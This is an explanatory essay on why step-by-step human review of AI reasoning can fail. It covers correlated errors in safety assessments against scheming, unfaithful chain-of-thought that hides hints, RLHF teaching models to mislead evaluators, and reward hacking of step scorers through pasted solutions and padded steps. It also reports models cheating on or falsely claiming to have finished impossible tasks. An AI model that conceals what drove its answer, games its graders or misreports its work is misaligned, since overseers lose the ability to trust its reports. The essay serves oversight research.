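Several arguments for the same conclusion can share a weakness, just as several evaluators can. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research would be used in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

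In one hypothetical case, ten papers each give evidence that a new AI agent isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave without anyone having noticed. The risk is then much higher than this assessment suggests, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

Suppose each paper concludes that the agent isn't scheming and gives itself a 10% chance of being wrong. If the agent is scheming, all ten papers are wrong. With independent errors, the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if half of each paper's 10% comes from the shared theory, there is a 5% chance that the theory is false and all ten papers are wrong together. The assessment has understated the chance of this by a factor of 500 million, although every paper's 10% was accurate. (A paper can state an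 accurate uncertainty without its writer knowing about the assumption. The 10% might come from the record of similar papers, one in ten of which turned out to be wrong for whatever reason.)

Bowkis and colleagues attribute such correlations to agents that may share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and assumptions and methods common across the research. They expect the similarity between agents to make AI research more correlated than human research. That is plausible, but their argument is conceptual and they don't measure the correlation. Human researchers also share assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues worry that safety researchers won't get the same chance to correct a mistake, because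 people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous agent.

One way to look for shared assumptions is to list what each paper takes for granted and ask how much of the assessment would still hold if each item were false. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of which claims depend on which others, with probabilities attached. A hospital that plants false steps to measure its pharmacists' error rate can also count how often two of them miss the same one. If each misses 30% and their errors are independent, both should miss the same step about 9% of the time, so a figure of 25% would show that they share a weakness. This test would not detect a shared weakness for errors that nobody thought to plant.

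Comparing papers two at a time may also fail to show that their errors are related. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten papers are wrong, a 90% chance that exactly one is wrong (each equally likely), and a 9% chance that none is. Each paper is then wrong 10% of the time, and any two are both wrong 1% of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But the chance that all ten are wrong is 1%, while if the errors were independent it would be one in ten billion.

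Dependence can also appear suddenly. Some of the papers might assume that an agent can't interfere with its own training (gradient hacking). As long as no agent can do this, the assumption causes no errors, so the papers' record doesn't reveal it. If the next agent learns to do it, all the papers that relied on the assumption fail together. A small set of key papers would make shared assumptions easier to find, but if an AI agent chooses the set, the reviewers have to trust its judgement about what to leave out.

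## What the approved steps leave out

Pharmacists can vote only on the steps the AI wrote, no matter how many of them vote. Suppose this patient has healthy kidneys, so the 150 mg limit is right, and takes two 50 mg tablets a day, but also takes a second medicine that adds 60 mg of the same drug. The total is 160 mg, so the patient is over the limit even though steps 1, 2 and 4 are all true.

According to step 3, the patient takes 100 mg a day. If that means 100 mg from these tablets, step 3 is true, but step 5 doesn't follow from it. If it means 100 mg in total, step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. Either way, the argument needs another premise, "The patient gets this drug from no other source". The argument counted as valid earlier only because everyone took that premise for granted. A pharmacist who assumes it without noticing has no chance to reject it.

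The sum of the uncertainties doesn't account for the missing premise either. If the pharmacist is certain of all three stated premises, the sum is zero. But if one in twenty patients on these tablets also takes the second medicine, there is a 5% chance that the missing premise is false. The pharmacist could check the premise by asking the patient if it were written down, but somebody would first have to notice that it was missing.

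### When one more fact reverses the argument

Adding a premise to a valid argument can't make it invalid. If the stated premises and "no other source" together guarantee that the dose is within the limit, they still do when someone adds that the patient takes a second medicine. The new fact contradicts "no other source", so the argument is unsound, but it is still valid. An evaluator who is right about every premise and every inference of a valid argument therefore doesn't need to know anything else.

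The premises of an inductive argument make its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, so two inductive arguments with true premises can strongly support opposite conclusions. Suppose that 99% of adults who take two tablets of a certain medicine a day come to no harm. A patient who is an adult and takes that dose will almost certainly come to no harm. Suppose also that the patient takes a second medicine, and that 90% of adults who take both at the patient's doses do come to harm. Harm is then likely. All these premises can be true together because few people take both medicines. The philosopher Carl Hempel discussed such pairs of arguments in 1960 as "inductive inconsistencies". Two deductively valid arguments with true premises can never conflict like this, since both conclusions would have to be true.

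The usual answer is the requirement of total evidence, a name that comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Anyone who uses an inductive argument to decide how strongly to believe something should take into account all the relevant evidence they have. A pharmacist who knows about the second medicine has to use the 90% figure and ignore the 99%. Hempel pointed out that this is a rule about applying arguments, not a test that an argument can pass or fail by itself. The first argument is still a perfectly good inference from its own premises, and a pharmacist could tick every line of it. No line says "and nothing else we know matters". (Valid arguments from known premises meet the requirement automatically, because whatever follows from part of the evidence also follows from all of it.)

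The requirement covers only what the evaluator knows. The AI chooses which facts to show the pharmacist, and it can mislead using only true ones. Suppose that a study of a safe drug reports no harm 90% of the time, and a study of an unsafe drug 50% of the time. The AI cites five studies that found no harm. If no other studies exist, this result is about 19 times as likely with a safe drug as with an unsafe one (1.8⁵), and someone who started at 50% should now be 95% confident that the drug is safe. But if the AI picked the five favourable studies from a total of twenty, the pharmacist would see the same accurate citations, and they would be almost no evidence that the drug is safe. Even an unsafe drug would have at least five favourable studies out of twenty 99.4% of the time, so confidence should rise only from 50% to about 50.1%.

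### Hiding the answer from the reader

One way to look for missing premises is to remove the conclusion and see whether a reader can recover it. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six AI models answer multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, in six languages. They translated the reasoning into English and cut the final answer. Evaluators saw the question, the options and the remaining reasoning, then chose the option that the reasoning supported or marked it "inconclusive".

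In one case the question was what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. The reasoning, originally in Korean, lists India, China and other populous countries as part of this group, notes that a precise figure would need more data, and gives 40% or 55% as possible answers. An evaluator going step by step might find little to object to, but someone who has to pick an answer can't tell from the reasoning which one to choose.

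People made only 72 of these judgements, and pairs of annotators agreed 80% of the time. An AI judge made the other 65,000 or so. It judged that the reasoning failed to support the model's own answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English cases, depending on the model, and in 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean cases, though translation may explain some of the difference. When the answer was wrong, the rates rose to 3.4% to 12.9% for English and 18.0% to 28.1% for Korean.

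I wouldn't rely on the exact rates, because the AI judge matched the answer people had agreed on in only 15 of 24 cases. The judge also seems to have misread one of the published examples. The reasoning there rejects the option that Africa has the lowest economic growth and chooses the one that its growth is steady, but the judge read it as supporting the lowest-growth option.

Hiding the answer is still useful because it exposes missing premises that the reader can't supply, but it doesn't expose those that everyone supplies without thinking. Given the first four steps of the tablet argument, most pharmacists would answer that the dose is within the limit, because they would make the same unstated assumption as the AI.

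### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

The written steps can also leave out how the AI got its answer. Suppose the doctor's question ended with "I assume this is fine?", and the AI took its answer from that remark, then wrote five steps to fit. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the AI actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the question reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when some of it bypasses them.

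To test for the shortcut, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025. In their test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights.

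Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured it, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen key 79.4% of the time, but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

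These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. They come from an AI judge that checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which started with a keyword search, put the overall acknowledgement rate at 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. So no single number can yet describe how faithful a model is, but every model sometimes left out the hint that had changed its answer.

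What an evaluator learns also depends on which text they read. These models first produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, the working text mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the hint may be missing simply because final answers are short and usually just argue for the chosen option. Either way, a pharmacist who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, the company released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with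 the help of another model.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, and a short text can't include everything that influenced it. In experiments with three small models, they found that a hint could influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps didn't mention it. For example, a hint such as a professor's opinion might bias the model's description of each option, and those descriptions might then determine the answer.

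Zaman and Srivastava also let the models answer repeatedly and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, because the rate should stay flat if the model were unfaithful. I doubt this follows. A model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but it still leaves the hint out of most of its explanations.

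Their distinction matters more to researchers who want to know what written reasoning is than to the pharmacist. Whichever word is right, the pharmacist usually gets one explanation and can't see the hint in it.

### Right answers with irrelevant reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and a correct path. The models learned to write such a record before giving their own path. Unlike reasoning in English, these records follow exact rules, so a program could check every step.

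The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the search record of an unrelated maze.

| Training on 500,000 mazes | Correct paths | Valid search records among the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | none written |
| Paths and matching records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and swapped records | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing out a search greatly helped the models, even when it was a search of the wrong maze. When the mazes were unlike those in training, even the models with matching records often reached a correct path after an invalid search. On the longest problems in a separate test, the search was valid for only 51.8% of the correct paths. In the Quanta article, Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind the experiment, compares this kind of text to words people mumble to jog their memory.

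The models in this experiment are tiny and perform one task, and the researchers deliberately taught some of them to write nonsense. Large language models learn from human text, in which the words usually relate to the subject. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do worse without its written steps even when those steps don't mean what they appear to mean.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested larger models on ordinary mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in one step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer shifted. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, because intact earlier steps might make up for one damaged step. They called a step decorative if the average shift was no more than half a percentage point. By that measure, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps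 and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Removing the half of the steps with the smallest average shifts barely hurt performance.

A decorative step can be true and may help a human reader, but approving it reveals little about how the model got its answer. Decorative steps might also help explain why most of the false steps behind right answers in the physics study by Yeadon's group did no damage.

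### When the origin of the answer matters

The conclusion of a sound argument is still true even if the AI copied it from an answer key, or guessed it and then worked backwards. So the pharmacist can approve the tablet argument, once "no other source" has been added and checked, even if the AI was only repeating the doctor.

An argument that supports a conclusion doesn't necessarily explain how the writer reached it. People, including researchers, often confuse the two. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also treated it as a way of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

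The strength of an inductive argument depends on how the writer chose the premises. An AI that had already settled on "safe" and then looked for support would cite the five favourable studies out of twenty. If the pharmacist knew that, the citations would be very weak evidence, though each would still be accurate. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore often a reason to suspect that the AI left something out.

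Faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the AI. Suppose the pharmacist has approved a hundred of its careful dose arguments, and all the doses were fine. The arguments supported those doses, but they are no evidence that the AI would catch an error. It may simply have been agreeing with the doctor, who was right every time. If so, when the doctor makes a mistake, the AI will write five equally neat steps in favour of the wrong dose.

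A record of correct answers is evidence by itself, at least for similar cases. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this point in the Quanta article using AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold offers no written reasoning, but scientists rely on it because its predictions seem to work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI would likewise rather discuss what reasoning models can do than why they can do it. That is fine where someone can check the results. Mitchell still wants "the right answer for the right reason", and the reason matters when the next case differs from all the earlier ones. The record is weak evidence for such a case, and the pharmacist would have to rely on the reasoning as a description of how the AI works.

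### Tasks too hard to do without writing

The main reply to the hint experiments is that a model can follow the hints they used, such as an answer suggested by a professor, without any written work. On a task too hard to do without writing, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the steps it actually takes should appear there.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher. One required the model to count the characters in a line of Latin and add 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue.

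That result is striking, but it uses a generous definition of "faithful". In one of METR's examples, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the reasoning includes the whole calculation, even though the model gives a false account of where it came from. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with hard clues. METR had also specially prompted the models to follow the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

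Dhoot (2026), in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated a related experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them silently followed simple hints to a wrong answer more often than they chose that answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, it was never more than 5 points. This may be partly because the models mostly ignored the harder hints, as Dhoot acknowledges. Sometimes the rationalising was visible. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, worked out that the answer should be A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

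Which tasks require written reasoning depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed to write out the multiplication of two large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Evidence that one model has to write out its reasoning on a task therefore doesn't carry over to a stronger model. Even when the models could conceal a hint, they did so less than 30% of the time if nobody had asked them to. Dhoot suspects that mentioning hints is a habit from training that further training could remove.

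Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, a reader may not be able to understand what it writes. In an extreme case, the maze models with swapped records did far better with their text than models that wrote none, even though the text described the wrong maze. METR and Dhoot both say their argument depends on the reasoning staying legible, which it mostly has so far.

The reply reassures the pharmacist most about the arithmetic, which was the easiest part to check anyway. An AI may have to write out a long calculation, but it can state "This patient's safe limit is 150 mg" without any working to show whether the number came from a handbook, from the doctor's question or from neither. It can also fail to ask about a second medicine without writing anything down.

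## What happens when an AI is trained to win approval

The pharmacist in the tablet example approves 95% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones. Those rates describe how the pharmacist judges the steps an AI happens to write, and they may no longer hold once a developer trains the AI on the pharmacist's verdicts.

In each round of training, the AI proposes several versions of a step, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring versions more common. Human scores are expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rest. The AI is rewarded for writing "This patient's safe limit is 150 mg" whenever the pharmacist would approve it, because no part of the process checks the patient's kidneys.

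True steps still get more reward on average, because the pharmacist approves them more often. But the AI can't always write a step that is both true and likely to be approved. If this patient's limit isn't in the file, the honest step is "I don't know the limit", and an evaluator who wants an answer may well prefer a step that confidently states 150 mg.

### A false-approval rate that moves

Suppose that after training 5% of the AI's steps are wrong instead of 2%, and that the pharmacist approves 80% of the wrong ones instead of 30%. (These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones.)

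| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong | 2% | 5% |
| Wrong steps the pharmacist approves | 30% | 80% |
| Correct steps the pharmacist approves | 95% | 95% |
| All steps the pharmacist approves | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Approved steps that are wrong | 0.64% | 4.2% |
| Chance that twenty approved steps are all correct, if errors are independent | 88% | 42% |

Either change alone would have lowered the 88% only to about 72%. The pharmacist approves slightly more steps than before, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would think the AI had improved.

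The pharmacist's approval rate for wrong steps can rise from 30% to 80% even if the pharmacist catches each kind of error as often as before. Suppose that three quarters of the original wrong steps were arithmetic slips, which the pharmacist approves 10% of the time, and the rest were bad limits, which the pharmacist approves 90% of the time. The average is then 30%. If training shifts the mix until seven in eight wrong steps are bad limits, the average rises to 80%.

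The false-approval rate can rise even as approved steps become more reliable. If training removed every slip and added no bad limits, the pharmacist would approve 90% of the remaining wrong steps, but only 0.47% of approved steps would be wrong, a smaller share than before. The harm comes from new errors that the pharmacist approves. A hospital that measured its pharmacists' error rate before the training therefore has to measure it again afterwards, using the kinds of errors the trained AI makes, and also remeasure how often the AI makes them.

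### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Researchers first scored reasoning steps because AI models were reaching right answers by wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a model on grade-school problems. One version imitated complete solutions that people had written, while the other learned only from whether its final answers were right. They gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time, but human raters found a faulty step behind 11.4% of the first version's right answers and 19.8% of the second's. In one solution, the second version reached the correct number of face masks, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

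The researchers also asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 AI-written solutions, and trained a reward model on the resulting step labels. When they used this model to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem, the rate of faulty reasoning fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. With a reward model trained only on final answers, the rate fell almost as far, to 4.4%. That model's scores agreed with the step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

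"Faulty" here means that a rater objected, so errors that both annotators and raters missed don't count. Leaving them out probably made little difference for school mathematics, since the annotators could see a correct solution, but it would matter more for dose limits.

Lightman and colleagues made a similar comparison on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and found that reward models trained on steps beat those trained on outcomes at every amount of data. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the accuracy of their step-trained method as 78.2%. In the controlled comparison, a large reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear what to compare step labels with. Checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and they think MATH exaggerates that weakness. When the large reward model was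 used to judge outcomes instead, outcome training did noticeably better, though still worse than step training.

Research has moved on from these results, partly because labelling steps by hand is so expensive. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes three later approaches: programs that construct the labels automatically, estimates of an action's value from eventual outcomes, and step checkers trained with formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the surprise in the 2022 results. Its method rewards a checking model only for predicting whether a whole solution is right, on the theory that the model will have to judge the steps to do so. Step scoring has also spread beyond mathematics; *BioPRM* (2026), for example, applies it to laboratory protocols in biology. Learned scorers typically fail on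 mathematics harder than the problems they learned from, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025).

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how approval training affects human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard version of the loop above. The researchers trained small models on two tasks, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which.

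In the first task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to the story. One reward model imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and another imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. In a pilot study, people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

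| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise didn't come from easy questions dropping out. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

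The trained story model invented more plausible evidence and stuck to one answer, while the untrained one sometimes argued for one answer and then defended another. The trained model's programs were harder to follow and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

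The students' starting rate is almost the same as the pharmacist's 30%. If the pharmacist's rate also rose to 47.9% and the AI still got 2% of steps wrong, the chance that twenty approved steps are all correct would fall from 88% to 81%. The illustrative drop to 42% is therefore much worse than this experiment supports, and even the 81% figure assumes that results for whole programs apply to individual steps.

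### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment but found problems with it, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut each story so short that, in GPT-4o's judgement, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not check answers against it. Under these conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time and made up quotations to support it.

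They then fixed the setup with general preferences by giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many companies also have to cut off long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. This reply has some merit, since a pharmacist without a blood test can't check the 150 mg limit either. But the original paper didn't mention these choices and presented its setup as ordinary practice. The story results are therefore decent evidence of what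 happens when neither the AI nor its scorer can find the truth, but they are poor evidence of how common that situation is.

The critique refutes less of the original study than its title suggests. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. (Even if the share of wrong answers that people approved had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original, approved wrong answers would have fallen from about 24% of all answers to 20%.) In the programming task, the experiment's code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the length of programs, which may have made the programs denser. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task. They also accept that training on feedback creates an incentive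 to mislead people, and say this has happened in released products that learned from their users' ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other settings. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's responses got the top rating for satisfaction. In a test where it advised shoppers, the assistant also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, for example by citing only the five favourable studies out of twenty.

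### Gaming a step scorer

Wen's evaluators judged whole answers. Experiments that reward separate steps mostly use AI scorers, and the trained models have found crude ways to raise their scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three. In one, the model attempted the problem, failed, and then pasted in a different problem that was already solved. The scorer gave the whole text full marks. In another, 40% of the reward came from the average score of the steps, and the model wrote more and more steps. Extra steps can raise that average. If one step in five is bad, the average is 80%, and adding fifteen trivially true steps raises it to 95%. In the third, the reward carried no penalty for writing too few steps, and solutions shrank to a single step.

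A person would notice a pasted problem at once, but padding is harder to object to because each added step may be true. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied models that explain decisions about whether software may perform an action. A program can determine exactly which reasons matter to such a decision. The researchers trained a model against deliberately flawed scorers while this check ran alongside, and the model learned to pad. It kept padding when applied to 14 publicly available rule sets, and the usual overall accuracy score didn't reveal the padding.

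Developers can look for such tricks by tracking the learned score alongside the true accuracy, as *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does with competition mathematics. If the scorer works, both should rise. However, measuring accuracy requires known answers, which are available for old competition problems but not for this patient's limit.

The results of training depend heavily on the quality of the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with an AI grader that awarded credit for meeting listed criteria. A panel of stronger AI graders then judged how much of the newly awarded credit was undeserved. With the weak grader GPT-4o-mini, the undeserved share had risen by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science by the end of training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine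 and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The panel can be wrong too, but a separate medical test showed a similar difference. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

This is the closest measurement to the pharmacist's 0.64% and 4.2%, because it gives the share of *approvals* that are mistaken. It suggests that with a good enough evaluator, that share doesn't have to rise during training, at least for a while. About a fifth of the new credit was still undeserved.

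### Training for reasoning that is easier to check

A developer can also train the AI to write reasoning that evaluators judge more accurately. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with three roles in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

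During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used only the small verifier. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions.

Both provers had the same incentive to win acceptance, but the developer also required the helpful prover's solutions to be correct. A developer with an answer key can easily impose that requirement. If the developer can judge correctness only by the pharmacist's approval, the developer can't reward the helpful prover without also rewarding the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their method could help with models more capable than people. For questions whose answers nobody can check, that depends on whether the helpful behavior learned on questions with known answers carries over.

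### Errors where reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise the same worry about the plan to hand safety research to AI agents. Some research tasks, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another, have no clear criterion of success, and humans judge them in systematically flawed ways. Training on human feedback optimises research to *look* correct to its reviewers. The remaining errors will then be the kinds that reviewers don't spot, and further training could make them even harder to find.

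If reviewers' objections remove the errors they notice, a disproportionate share of the remaining errors will almost necessarily be ones they don't notice, as with the slips and the bad limits. The same is true of human researchers who write for journal referees, though Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to face more pressure to satisfy reviewers. They also make the stronger prediction that AI-written research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research.

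Current models make serious errors on difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, and developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These figures don't show that training for approval caused the behaviour. They also can't show that reviewers miss it, because somebody had to detect each case to count it. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The programming result from Wen's team and the results with the weak grader in medicine and science support the proposed mechanism, but neither involved open-ended research. The result with the strong grader is evidence that the outcome isn't inevitable, though it may not reassure people who expect AI agents to become more capable than their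 reviewers.

The paper also predicts mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to that model. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that. But reviewers can learn to spot some unfamiliar errors. Once a reviewer has seen this one, they will check file names, and their objections will train the mistake away. The unfamiliar errors that reviewers never learn to recognise will last, and whether AI research will contain many of them is an open question. A third prediction, that people won't be able to follow some future safety arguments at all, has less to do with training.

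Researchers could test the main prediction by training an agent on approval from non-specialists and having specialists count the errors the non-specialists miss before and after training. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks of this kind for related experiments, along with finished research projects too recent for the agent to have read about. No such count seems to have been published yet for AI safety research.

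### Why scoring steps may still be safer

Rewarding results instead isn't necessarily better, because it can give an AI a reason to influence the people who judge it. Suppose an AI advises the same hospital every day and is rewarded for the staff's total satisfaction over a year. It could get more reward by making the doctors easier to please, for example by getting them used to accepting the limits it gives without a source. Uesato and colleagues argue that scoring each action separately removes this incentive. If the pharmacist scores step 4 when the AI proposes it, and nothing later changes that score, the AI gains nothing on step 4 from its influence on next month's pharmacist, though it still gains from making step 4 look right today.

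Their general rule is to reward outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and steps otherwise. A reliable blood test would correct the 150 mg limit, which approval could not do, but the developer would have to give patients the wrong dose to learn from it. *RLHS* (2025) tests an approach between the two, in which raters judge an AI's advice only after seeing its simulated consequences. Models trained on these ratings did better on every measure than models trained on immediate approval.

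The experiments so far give the reply some support. Step training produced fewer faulty steps in the 2022 comparison, and *ScalePRM* found that a reward from a checker that reviewed the steps worked better than a reward for known right answers. These experiments were in mathematics, however, where a false step usually spoils the answer. Uesato and colleagues expect step training and outcome training to differ more in other areas, since manipulating a customer, for example, can raise the customer's satisfaction.

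Developers can also reduce the pressure to bluff by letting the AI decline to answer. When the researchers let one of their step-scored models skip the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, its rate of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. An AI that could do the same at step 4 would leave the limit blank, provided its reward model had learned to give low confidence to a limit the pharmacist would have approved.

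## Letting a second AI look for the false step

The pharmacist approved the 150 mg limit because none of the five steps mentioned the patient's kidneys. A second AI with access to the patient's file could have added, "Step 4 is wrong. This patient has kidney disease, so the limit is 80 mg." The pharmacist would then have known which step to check and what to look for. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers and a judge decides which one won.

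Suppose the second AI exposed 80% of the wrong steps that the pharmacist would otherwise approve, and never talked the pharmacist out of a correct one. The share of approved steps that are wrong would fall from 0.64% to about 0.13%, and the upper bound on the chance that a twenty-step chain contains a wrong step would fall from 12.8% to 2.6%. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the second AI can't expose an error that depends on the kidney disease if nobody has diagnosed it, and an AI that wins by persuading the judge may also win by attacking correct steps.

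*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates debate with a person choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no reply and loses. They could have argued about the heat or the jet lag instead. But if the first AI is good at debating, it chose its strongest objection, so its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too. Similarly, if a capable opponent had every reason to attack a step but didn't, that step deserves more trust than one the pharmacist merely ticked.

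### Splitting a claim until a person can judge it

In recursive debate, a person judges only one small part of an argument that is too long for anyone to read in full. The AI that defends a claim splits it into subclaims that together imply it. Its opponent picks one to challenge, the defender splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what remains. If every split halves the argument, 14 rounds are enough to narrow the roughly 11,000 steps of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof to one.

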